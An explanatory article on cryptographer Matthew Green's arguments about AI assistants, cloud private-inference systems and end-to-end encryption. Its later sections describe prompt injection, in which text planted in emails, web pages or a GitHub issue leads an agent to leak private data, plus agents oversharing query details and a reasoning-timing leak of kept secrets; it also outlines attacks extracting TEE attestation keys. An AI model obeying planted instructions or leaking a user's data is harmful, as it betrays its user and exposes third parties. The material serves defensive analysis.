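# Matthew Green on AI assistants, agents and the future of end-to-end encryption

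## What end-to-end encryption promises and where AI assistants enter

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the servers that relay their messages cannot read them. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use it by default, and WhatsApp has around three billion users. Phone makers and messaging companies have recently begun adding AI assistants that summarize conversations, draft replies or listen to calls for signs of fraud. An assistant has to read a message before it can do anything with it, and it often does so on a company's computers.

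Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote about the resulting conflict on his blog on 17 January 2025. He had taken an interest in Apple Intelligence (Apple's AI features), Google's scam-call detection, and European proposals to make companies scan private messages for illegal content. Prompted by a new paper from researchers at New York University and Cornell, he asked whether encrypted privacy has a future even if nobody breaks the encryption.

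### One message, from phone to phone

Suppose Alice sends Bob an iMessage. When Bob first turned on iMessage, his phone generated pairs of public and secret keys. It sent the public keys to an Apple directory that links them to his phone number or email address, according to Apple's *iMessage security overview*. The secret keys stayed on the phone. Alice's phone now uses Bob's public key to turn her readable message, the plaintext, into scrambled ciphertext. Apple's server passes the ciphertext to Bob's phone, which decrypts it with the secret key, so the plaintext exists only on the two phones.

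End-to-end encryption generally leaves metadata exposed, so the company that carries the messages can still learn who wrote to whom and when. The standard for protecting content is very strict. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025), the paper that prompted Green's post, gives the formal version. An outsider who knows only the length of a message must be unable to guess anything about what it says, even its first letter, noticeably better than by chance. A hacker who breaks into the server, a curious employee or a police force with a warrant gets only ciphertext.

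Alice and Bob still have to trust the app, since the company usually writes the encryption software. In early 2026 a group of WhatsApp users alleged in a class action that Meta, which owns the app, had secretly been able to read nearly everyone's messages for years. Green, in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, found no solid evidence in the complaint. He argued that a hidden upload on that scale would almost certainly leave traces in the app's code, which outside researchers can reverse-engineer. The Texas attorney general filed his own suit in May, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). The lawsuits concern whether the encryption is really there, while Green's argument about AI assumes that it is and that it works.

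### Why AI features are harder to encrypt

Green says end-to-end encryption began to spread around 2011, first in messaging apps. Phone makers later extended encryption to the data stored on phones and to cloud backups. He doesn't belittle the engineering, but he thinks the problem was relatively simple because servers didn't have to process the data. They could store and forward the ciphertext without decrypting it.

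When a feature has to compute something from the content, its designers usually have to either send plaintext to a server, which brings back the risks that encryption removed, or limit the feature to what the phone can process itself. Green's example is a phone that recognizes text in photos. Even a top-end iPhone typically processes photos only when it is plugged in at night, and many people own phones that cost a couple of hundred dollars rather than $1,400.

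AI makes it far more tempting to process private data on a server. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference, and a language model needs that input to be readable, not encrypted. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters and need data-center hardware, while smaller ones fit on a phone and handle lighter jobs. Green expected much of the remaining work, and the private data it requires, to move to remote machines. He expected agents, AI systems that take actions for a user as well as producing text, to add to the pressure because they need to see nearly everything their owners have. His forecast has held up so far. *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (June 2026) describes a new Siri that would draw on messages and schedules and rely on models in Apple's and Google's data centers.

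### The guarantee and the promise

Green's central distinction is between what the encryption guarantees and what the company tells its users. The encryption guarantees that while a message is being delivered, its plaintext is accessible only on the participants' devices. The one large exception is anyone with whom the participants *or their devices* share it. If Bob takes a screenshot, keeps an unencrypted backup or hands over his phone in a lawsuit, the encryption has not failed, because it only protects the message until it arrives.

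Companies promise something broader. Apple says it "can't decrypt the data" in iMessage. WhatsApp tells users in its Help Center that nobody in between can read their messages, "not even WhatsApp", a line quoted in Fact Crescendo's *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp*. Most people would take these promises to cover any access the company might have to their messages, not only access while the messages are in transit. The difference hardly mattered as long as the company had no other way to get the plaintext, but a cloud AI feature can give it one.

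In Green's iMessage example, Bob's iPhone receives and decrypts Alice's message, then uploads the plaintext to a different set of Apple servers, where Apple can read it. The encryption guarantee still holds in what Green calls "the dullest technical sense". He leaves open whether Apple has kept its promise, but it is hard to see how it has, because Apple would be able to read messages it tells people it can't decrypt. Bob may have consented by turning the feature on, but if it was on by default, he had little to do with his device sharing the message. Alice didn't consent and may never find out.

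The case is hypothetical, and Green says he isn't picking on Apple, which uses trusted hardware (locked-down computers designed to keep even their operator from reading the data) for its own cloud processing. But the question about defaults does arise in practice. Knodel and colleagues note that Apple Intelligence was off by default when it launched in iOS 18.1 and on by default as of iOS 18.3.

In the second case, Alice is in a WhatsApp group, and another member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages to WhatsApp in plaintext. The guarantee holds here too, because a participant shared the messages. But this time it doesn't protect members who neither consented nor changed a setting, and who saw WhatsApp's assurance about encryption when the chat began.

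Something close to this already exists. EFF, the American digital-rights group, described in September 2025 two ways for a member to bring Meta's AI into a chat. Typing "@Meta AI" and a question sends that question to Meta without end-to-end encryption, and Meta may use it for training; the rest of the conversation stays protected. The "Summarize" feature sends the text of the chat through Meta's servers, on a system that Meta says prevents it from seeing the content. Summarize is nearly Green's example, with the difference that the data goes to trusted hardware, and Green himself has written that it should not reveal plaintext to Meta. Whether WhatsApp keeps its promise there depends on how good that hardware is. The "@Meta AI" route exposes less of the chat, though nothing stops a member from quoting other people in the question. (It may also be on its way out. Some users found in September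 2026 that it no longer worked in their groups, according to The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026), but WhatsApp had not confirmed a change.)

WhatsApp does offer the other members some protection through a setting, announced in *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025), that blocks people in a chat from exporting it or using its messages for AI features. As EFF points out, the setting is off by default, and any member can switch it off unless an administrator has locked the group's settings. In a one-to-one chat, neither person can lock it. The chat shows a notice when somebody changes the setting. This is a form of group consent in which members who don't object are treated as having agreed.

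### "But recipients could always share"

Encryption was never meant to govern what recipients do with a message. Bob could always have copied Alice's message into ChatGPT, and no cryptography could have stopped him. Green includes this limit in his own definition of the guarantee. The disagreement over AI features must therefore be about whether the company's promise is still true and who agreed to the change, not whether the features "break" the encryption.

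Knodel and colleagues address the copy-and-paste objection. When Bob pastes a message somewhere, he makes a deliberate choice and perhaps breaks a confidence, but the messaging company has broken no promise. With a built-in feature, the company that advertises the encryption also builds the feature and encourages people to use it, so disclosure happens routinely across all its users. In their comparison, a friend has to decide to show your letter to others, whereas a company can set up a phone to send copies automatically.

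I find no good answer to this among those who make the objection, at least where the company itself can read the copies.

Green wrote in a 2026 post on Siri that cryptography was meant to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't." When a cloud feature gives the company plaintext, users must again rely on its promise not to look.

### A test for compatibility

Knodel and colleagues, who posted their paper in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025, try to define when a company may add AI to an app and still call it end-to-end encrypted. They examine both the technology and the law, covering assistants that process messages and the use of messages to train models. Their analysis relies heavily on two definitions. They treat anything derived from a message, including a summary, as part of that message, and they treat everyone except the sender and recipients as a third party, including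 the company that runs the app.

Their test starts with where the model runs. A model on the user's own device is compatible with end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody uses the messages to train models on other people's devices. A design in which a server processes plaintext without special protection fails the test. A server could instead use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. This gives the same kind of security as end-to-end encryption, but it was far from practical. The paper cites an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. They judge that trusted hardware gives a different kind of security and does not pass.

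If a design trains a model on Alice's messages, whether it passes also depends on who can query that model. If other people can, the design fails however well the company protects the server, because the model's answers to them will depend partly on her messages, and models sometimes reproduce their training text almost word for word. A model that serves only one user can pass if its processing also passes.

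The authors note that no major app is end-to-end encrypted in the strictest sense, since conveniences such as link previews leak a little content. They accept small leaks that a user can switch off, but don't extend that tolerance to assistants, which may process far more content. If an app's assistant fails the test but users can turn it off throughout the app, the app drops to the same class as Zoom, where end-to-end encryption is optional. If they can't turn it off at all, the app falls into the class with no end-to-end encryption.

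Their recommendations follow from the test:

- **Training:** companies should not train shared models on end-to-end encrypted content.
- **Processing:** they should process messages on the device where possible. Elsewhere, no third party may see or use the content, and the company may use it only to fulfill that user's request.
- **Disclosure:** they should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. A caveat in a footnote is not enough.
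- **Consent:** assistants should generally be off until the user opts in, with separate consent for separate features and some provision for groups.

Read literally, the disclosure rule depends on the default setting, so it would exempt WhatsApp in Green's group case, where the feature is optional for the member who uses it. The fuller discussion closes this gap by asking any app in the lower classes to qualify its claim, including one with an optional assistant that fails the test. Knodel and colleagues also criticize the screen that WhatsApp showed first-time users of Meta AI in November 2024. It assured them that "personal messages" never go to Meta, but a user could easily mistake a message to Meta AI for a personal message.

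Knodel and colleagues also wrote an abstract for a conference talk on the same work. It contains no new study, and its recommendations are nearly the same, except that the one on processing covers only inference and bars third parties from any "plaintext-dependent versions" of the content. Green welcomed the original paper as a good first attempt at an important set of questions, but said he did not agree with every conclusion, without specifying which.

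### Whether consent law can help

Green tells readers not to expect the law to protect them. He thinks some companies will inform their users well to earn their trust. He expects others in the United States to bury the consent in terms of service that nobody reads, and he expects a new kind of cookie banner in Europe. If AI processing becomes as common as its promoters predict, he doubts that people will still have much choice about refusing it.

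*AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, largely agrees with him about consent. It calls the idea that customers really consent to terms of service "largely a farce", although courts generally treat those terms as binding. European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, but a company can often avoid asking for it by relying on its "legitimate interests" instead. Users are also confused about what they would be consenting to. In June 2026, ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) debunked a chain message that was circulating again, which claimed that Meta's AI would read all private chats unless administrators changed a setting.

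Green's pessimism is less convincing for laws against deception, which apply to the promise itself. Zoom settled with the US Federal Trade Commission after advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide on all calls, and Knodel and colleagues think a messaging company that made a similar claim would run the same risk. But the commission chooses its cases, and a company can protect itself by wording its promise more carefully. The promise would then be honest, but Alice would still have no say in what Bob's phone does with her messages. Consent law doesn't serve her well either, because it treats permission as an individual matter and a group chat belongs to several people. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) advise someone in her position to talk to her contacts and make sure they aren't inviting bots into the conversation.

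## Processing private messages in the cloud

When Bob asks his phone to summarize a long thread from Alice, the phone can process the messages itself or send them to a more powerful computer. Processing them on the phone is safer. Apple gives two reasons in *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced its system for AI in the cloud: data spread across users' devices offers no central point to attack, and Apple keeps no privileged access to those devices.

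Memory and battery life limit what a phone can do, though, and companies now want to send data to the cloud that used to stay on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists end-to-end encrypted messages among the data that a helpful assistant needs, along with audio and the contents of the screen. On an ordinary AI server, all of this would be in plaintext on a machine that administrators can log into. Apple points out that a software update could accidentally start logging the data, or someone fixing a server during an outage could accidentally copy it.

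### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would, in principle, remove the dilemma, because the server would run the model on ciphertext and only Bob's phone could read the resulting summary. In a footnote to his January 2025 post on Cryptography Engineering, Green wrote that the best schemes only worked for very small models, which a weak phone could run anyway. He suspected that this barrier would last a long time.

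These schemes are slow because of how they compute on encrypted data. Much of the research on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into a single ciphertext. The server can add and multiply those numbers without seeing them, but a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it. This refresh, called bootstrapping, takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Language models also use functions that aren't built from addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate them with polynomials.

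In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). One pass took 366.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip. THOR, a 2025 method, took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Without encryption, the chip would need a small fraction of a second.

A single pass yields roughly the first token of a reply. Writing a whole reply is harder, because the server must choose each token without learning what it is and then feed it back into the model. Kanpak and Unat (2026) did this in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each further token took 544 seconds, so a 100-token summary would take more than sixteen hours. For the eight-billion-parameter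 model, they projected about 26 minutes per token for the refreshing alone, even with a very short prompt.

Green's footnote is therefore partly out of date. An eight-billion-parameter model is not tiny, and cutting the time by a factor of 4.5 is real progress. But the method is still thousands of times too slow for a phone assistant, and adding more chips doesn't reliably help. *TurboFHE* (2026) tested an earlier system on a workstation and found that it ran slower on eight graphics cards than on four, because the links between the cards couldn't keep up. The paper's own software is designed to plan around such bottlenecks.

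A reader who works on internet privacy standards complained under Green's post that he had ignored multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of the data and none can read it alone. The complaint is fair, because this method usually takes much less computation. As Fan and colleagues note, though, such systems send large volumes of data between the computers throughout the calculation, and users have to trust the computers' operators not to pool their shares.

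### One request through Apple's servers

Apple's compromise is to process plaintext on a server that Apple itself can't look into. Green calls this private inference.

Bob's phone asks for a server to produce his summary. Apple's system offers a group of machines that are likely to be free. The phone checks that each one has a valid certificate, then encrypts the request so that only those machines can open it. Apple issues a server's certificate after photographing its components at the factory, sealing it with a tamper switch and inspecting it again at the data center, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Bob has to trust this inspection and trust his phone's software to refuse any machine without a valid certificate.

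When the server starts, a feature called Secure Boot allows only an approved operating system to load, and code signing then blocks any program that lacks Apple's signature. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging. For these protections, Bob relies on Apple's chips and on its care with its signing keys. Code signing keeps out an intruder's software, but it doesn't block a harmful program that Apple itself has signed.

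Attestation is meant to cover that case. The server produces a signed hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. Bob's phone looks for the same fingerprint in a public log and sends nothing if it isn't there. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection, and it publishes the software so that researchers can look for flaws or code that secretly copies data. This protects Bob only if the signing key has never leaked from the chip and somebody competent examines the software. Green regretted that Apple would not publish all the source code. Apple also gives itself up to 90 days to release a version after logging it, so the software might handle people's data before researchers can find a problem.

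Bob's request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides his internet address, and it carries a single-use credential that proves he is a legitimate user without identifying him. Apple's equipment therefore can't tell whose request it is routing. An attacker who took over one server would see any requests that happened to arrive there, but couldn't steer Bob's messages to it without also controlling both the relay and Apple's routing.

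Then the server decrypts the thread, and the model reads it in plaintext. The thread's privacy now depends on the hardware resisting tampering and the software having no serious bugs. When the summary is ready, the software deletes the request. As a further safeguard, the server picks new random storage keys every time it restarts, so it can't recover anything it wrote to disk before the restart. Bob can't watch the deletion happen, so his evidence for it is the published code and the attestation that the server is running that code.

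In January 2025 Green called Apple's arrangement a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". He wrote that it gathers a lot of valuable data in one place and depends on Apple getting many complicated features right, whereas encryption depends on mathematics. He also thought it much better than the servers of companies like OpenAI, where employees can presumably log in and access the data. Both judgments hold up well against Apple's own description, since a data center gives up the dispersal that Apple praises in phones.

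In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system's most demanding requests would run in Google's data centers, using Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's security chip. Apple still decides which software its phones will accept. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the system, and it requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Not all the protections were in place at the start, and Apple said it would phase them in over a summer preview.

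Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering that month, found the details of the expansion "just a bit vague". He left it to security experts to argue over whether it would stop Cozy Bear, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence. But he thought it was probably good enough to keep Google and Apple out, which is what most people worry about. (His larger fear was what an agent might send out by itself, however good the server.)

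### Meta's and Google's versions

In January 2025 Green hoped that other companies would copy Apple's idea, and within a year two of the largest had done so. That April, Meta announced Private Processing, which would provide summaries and writing suggestions in WhatsApp. Green told WIRED then that he worried about private messages collecting on central servers. Deleting messages reduces this risk because an attacker who breaks in finds no archive, but one who stays undetected could read new messages as they arrive.

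Meta's design resembles Apple's, with an outside relay, anonymous credentials, attestation and deletion. The main difference is that Meta buys its trusted hardware from AMD and NVIDIA. Meta also places the log of approved software with another firm, currently Cloudflare, according to its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). Users can export a report showing which messages went to the servers and what software handled them.

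Meta's reliance on outside chipmakers usefully divides the trust. Apple makes its own chips, writes the software and signs both, whereas Meta would need a chipmaker's help, or a flaw in the chip, to forge an attestation. But more companies can now make a mistake that exposes Bob's messages. Meta admits that the NVIDIA chips it uses don't encrypt their own memory, and it treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope.

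Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs the models on chips of its own design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed it for the security firm NCC Group at Google's request. In the version they examined, a central Google system checked the servers' attestation and issued an authorization, and the phone relied on that authorization instead of checking the attestation itself. They concluded that the design strongly protects against a rogue employee, and that outsiders could not get at the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so."

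They thought this exception was unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip can always build in a way to copy data out of it. The same reasoning applies to Apple. But a company would find it harder to change the software secretly if phones check attestation against a public log. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence too.

### Attacks on the hardware

Trusted hardware encrypts what it writes to the computer's memory, so anyone who taps the memory should see only ciphertext. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped it with a device they built from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier estimates for such equipment had reached about $170,000.

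The researchers exploited a shortcut in the encryption on the Intel servers they tested, where the same data in the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext. They built a dictionary of ciphertexts whose contents they could work out, then watched the memory while the chip signed something and looked up the ciphertexts they saw. They recovered the secret key behind Intel's attestation from a fully updated machine, which let them make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine one. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from software running on AMD's latest server chips.

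The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Researchers at KU Leuven reported an even cheaper attack on Intel and AMD hardware, called Battering RAM, that used a module costing under 50 euros. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new work did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

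A guarded data center can keep strangers away from the chips, but the company running the service usually owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology that WhatsApp uses, describes the odd result that the user distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to attack the chips physically. The claim that "not even Meta" can read the messages therefore depends partly on Meta not tampering with its own servers.

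Phones can partly guard against stolen attestation keys by accepting only processors on an approved list, so that a key from a secondhand server is useless to a thief. Apple's hardware ledger works in a similar way, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized machines in an outside log. Neither measure would stop someone from tapping a machine already on the list.

A software attack from May 2026 is more awkward for AMD, which can't set it aside as a physical attack. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the current protection. They used an old flaw to load their own code onto the chip's security processor, then used a missing write protection to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a valid attestation for any version of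 the chip's firmware. The attack requires full control of the host computer, but the technology is meant to protect against an attacker who has that control. AMD acknowledged the flaw used in the first step and issued a security bulletin. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a service can avoid it by refusing chips of that generation.

### What auditors found

Most of the known problems in WhatsApp's system were in Meta's software, not in the chips. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch audit, which found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections.

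In one case, the server loaded some configuration settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have received a valid attestation. In another, nothing in the attestation showed that it was recent. Someone who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and kept receiving messages from phones that accepted it as genuine.

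Meta repaired both. It fully resolved 16 issues before launch, partly addressed four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. A separate audit by NCC Group produced 21 findings, according to heise's *Writing Help*. One of Meta's repairs shows how the layers depend on each other. The system used to accept whatever patch level the chip's firmware reported, but now checks it against a certificate from AMD. On a Milan chip, Shen and Qin's attack would defeat the new check, because the attack yields valid keys for every patch level.

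Trail of Bits concluded that trusted hardware can support private AI features if developers take enough care over the details, and that the flaws it found were not in the basic idea. Even so, its findings strongly support Green's argument that such systems depend on getting a lot of complicated engineering right. The audits also have limits. NCC Group's consultants spent 100 working days on Google's system, but their review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform underneath part of the system.

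### Whether it counts as end-to-end encryption

Before Meta and Google announced their systems, Knodel and colleagues had concluded that trusted hardware falls short of end-to-end encryption. The companies don't really dispute the technical point. Apple says that "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option" when a server has to read the request. Meta writes in its white paper that Private Processing is meant to preserve the same level of privacy but uses different technology with "different security guarantees."

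The companies argue that people want features that phones can't run, that homomorphic encryption can't yet deliver them, and that the realistic alternative is a server that employees can read. They are right that their systems are better than that alternative, and Green agrees. But Meta also tells the public that its system preserves WhatsApp's "core privacy promise", and on that claim Knodel and colleagues have the better argument. A hacker who breaks into the server that relays Alice's message gets ciphertext, while one who breaks into the server that summarizes it can get the messages there in plaintext. Meta acknowledges that each of these summarizing machines serves several users at once.

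## When an agent acts for its user

All of these systems try to protect Bob's messages while a model reads them. On 9 June 2026, the day after Apple announced its new Siri, Green argued on Cryptography Engineering that this protection covers only a small part of what an agent does. An assistant limited to private inference, he wrote, is like a human assistant who can read all your files but works in a windowless room with no phone or internet. It can summarize your messages and draft replies, and nothing leaks. Once it can search the web and write to other people, your privacy depends on what it sends, even if the servers are as secure as before.

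Phone agents already do some of this. Google's assistant, Gemini, can order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps, as Keverenge noted in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (2026). Users can also link Gemini to WhatsApp and have it send messages for them, according to EFF. Apple released its new Siri, called Siri AI, on 14 September, as MacDailyNews reported in *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026).

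### A business dinner for six

In Green's example, a user wants his agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent has to find an evening when everyone is in town and a suitable restaurant with a free table, then book the table and tell the guests.

Most of what the agent needs for the first two steps is in Bob's texts, emails and notes. The guests have told him when they are free, and one of them, Mike, has a severe allergy to Szechuan peppercorn. Bob could type all this in himself, but the agent is supposed to save him the trouble. To find the message that mentions the allergy, it has to be able to search all of his messages, including the conversation in which he learned that Mike was having an affair.

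The agent could search the messages each time Bob asks for something. Or, with less computation, it could read them as they arrive and keep a "memory" of facts that might be useful later. Green says the two can work equally well, but the memory is itself a sensitive record. Anyone who obtained it would learn the important parts of Bob's life without reading years of chat. If Bob deletes the conversation about the affair, the fact might also stay in the memory unless the software tracks where each fact came from.

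Next, the agent has to look for a restaurant. Green imagines it giving a powerful public model "a list of thirty detailed facts about my attendees" and asking for a place that suits everyone. A designer might well choose this because the public model is probably more capable than the private one. Green uses thirty as an illustration and did not measure what any real agent sends.

A restaurant search needs perhaps five of those facts: the date and time, the number of people, the neighborhood, the price range and the ingredient to avoid. It doesn't need the guests' names, the affair, the purpose of the meeting or which guest has the allergy. A more careful agent could even keep the allergy private by asking for every restaurant nearby with a table for six and checking the menus itself, though that would take more queries and more work from the weaker model. Even short queries reveal a lot about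 someone who sends them every day for years.

The agent's last step is to send invitations. A note explaining why the group isn't going to the Sichuan place would tell four other people about Mike's allergy, even if the note were encrypted in transit. Mike has no more say in this than Alice had over what Bob's phone uploaded. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes the same point about the contacts of people who let ChatGPT process their iMessages.

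One reader commented that Green had misunderstood Siri AI. According to this reader, the phone decides which requests go to the cloud, general knowledge comes from an index Apple compiles beforehand, and the agents can't reach the public internet. The reader hadn't kept the sources for this and wasn't sure how such an agent would book a table, but guessed that it might work through apps on the phone. If so, Siri wouldn't send thirty facts to a public model, but the restaurant app would still receive the booking, and under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that app's own privacy policy would apply.

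### The company behind the agent

Green considers two main adversaries in the post, before turning to governments. The first is a company that designs the agent and also runs the search engine or advertising business that receives its queries. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Private messages would be very valuable for targeting ads, but companies mostly can't read them.
2. An agent can read them, and it has to work out what its user wants.
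3. It turns those wants into queries, which the operator of the search engine sees.
4. The agent's designer decides how much detail goes into the queries.
5. If the designer also runs the search engine or sells ads, it can make more money from more detailed queries.

Such a company could therefore learn a lot from private messages without opening them, and would have a financial reason to. Green finds it hard to believe that the heads of the big technology companies haven't noticed this.

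The first four premises mostly describe how an agent works. The fifth is plausible, but an incentive isn't evidence that anyone has acted on it. A company also has a reputation to lose. Green himself calls Google "a reasonably good steward" of its users' data and knows of no major leak of their searches.

Companies' own statements offer some reassurance. Apple promises in its Siri notice that it doesn't use transcripts and related request data to build a marketing profile and never sells them. If Apple applies this to the agent's queries, it rules out the worst version of Green's scenario for Siri. But the promise doesn't limit what Apple collects, and Apple's *Siri Suggestions Search* allows the company to store search information with outside service providers. According to Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, Meta maintains that its assistant can't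 read messages unless users explicitly send them to it. Green wanted cryptography to replace promises like these about companies' conduct.

There is better evidence that assistants send more than they need. CyberScoop reported research which found that an older version of Siri sent the user's location with every request, whether or not the location mattered. It also sent messages dictated for WhatsApp to Apple's servers. Sending the extra data may simply have been convenient for the developers, and none of this points to an advertising scheme. That makes the thirty-fact query more believable, since an agent could overshare without anybody planning it.

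### Strangers who write to the agent

Green's second adversary is anyone who can get the agent to read their text. A language model receives its user's request and the emails or web pages it reads as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore put text in an email, message or web page that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after an older attack on databases. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* raised the problem when Apple announced the new Siri, noting that encryption can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

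Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Bob's agent meets all three. It needs his messages to learn about the guests, reads incoming mail and restaurants' web pages, and sends queries, bookings and invitations. If it lacked any one of these abilities, it couldn't arrange the dinner by itself.

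Willison's examples include a connector that lets AI agents work with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent using it could read public problem reports, which anyone can submit, as well as the user's private projects, and could publish proposed changes. Researchers found that a malicious report could lead an agent to reveal private data in a publicly proposed change. The agent already had permission for every step, so the attacker didn't need to break into GitHub or steal a password.

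He also lists fourteen earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by closing the route the data leaked through. Those fixes protect users of the affected product, but the model is still just as easy to mislead, and someone may connect it to another tool that opens a new route.

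Neither Willison nor Green gives a measured success rate for these attacks. Willison wrote in 2025 that a model had a "very good chance" of obeying a planted instruction, and Green wrote a year later that even the leading models still commonly fell for simple attacks. Willison is suspicious of filters whose sellers claim they catch 95% of attacks. Even if the claim is true, fifty out of a thousand malicious emails would get through, and a thousand emails cost almost nothing to send. Green warned in autumn 2026, in Cryptography Engineering's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, that an agent can stay within its technical limits and still obey the wrong person.

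### What the defenses cost

The most dependable defense is to remove one of the three conditions. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with the outside world. It lets ChatGPT read only saved copies of web pages and turns off file downloads, in-depth research and agent mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organizations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts on 4 June, five days before Green's post.

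With those limits, ChatGPT could suggest restaurants for Bob from old web pages, but, as in Green's windowless room, it couldn't check for a free table or book one. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users. Even with it on, malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, says it should substantially reduce the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee to prevent it, partly because apps that remain connected can still leak data.

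Developers can also separate trusted from untrusted input. One model might plan the dinner from Bob's request alone, while another, with no power to send anything, reads the emails and web pages and returns only specific details such as a date or an address. A malicious web page could then supply a false address but couldn't add a step to the plan. This makes the agent safer but less flexible. If Mike writes, "Can we do Thursday instead?", Bob probably wants the plan to change, even though the request came from someone else. Willison also points out that such designs are for developers and don't protect users who connect different tools themselves.

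Asking the user to confirm each action seems simpler, but it works better for invitations than for searches. Green's agent waits for its owner's approval before it sends invitations, and he mentions reading them carefully as a possible safeguard. That could catch an invitation to a stranger. But an agent may make dozens of searches, and Bob would have to check each one for facts that shouldn't be there. He would soon stop reading them or go back to booking dinners himself. Some companies are moving toward asking users for fewer approvals. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default on several plans for Claude Code, its programming agent, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*.

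A designer might also tell the agent not to reveal certain facts. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026), Green reported that the length and timing of a model's hidden reasoning can reveal a secret it has been instructed to keep. He added in August that other researchers had turned the post into a working attack. OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce his results, while Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

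Willison advises users to avoid combining the three conditions at all. For Bob, this could mean using two agents. The first would read his messages but be unable to contact anybody, and would give him a short list of requirements. After checking the list, he would pass it to a second agent that can search and book but can't see his messages. An attacker who fooled the second agent could steal only the few facts on the list, and the search company would learn no more than that. This would take Bob an extra minute or two per dinner, which seems worthwhile, though he would lose some of the convenience that companies are selling.

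### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, objects to giving agents this access at all. At Davos in January 2026, she argued that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack an agent's context window, the text the model is currently working with. Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026) also quotes her describing agents in operating systems as "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between the system and its apps. She accepts that Signal's encryption is mathematically sound, according to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*. But she argues that Signal can't guarantee privacy by itself once the operating system lets an agent read decrypted messages.

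In June she applied this to a suggestion from Microsoft's head of AI that Copilot, the company's assistant, could do a family's Christmas shopping by following their group chats. Copilot would need access to her credit card, calendar and Signal messages, and permission to write to her siblings. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said that for Signal this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor". The example closely resembles Green's example of the dinner.

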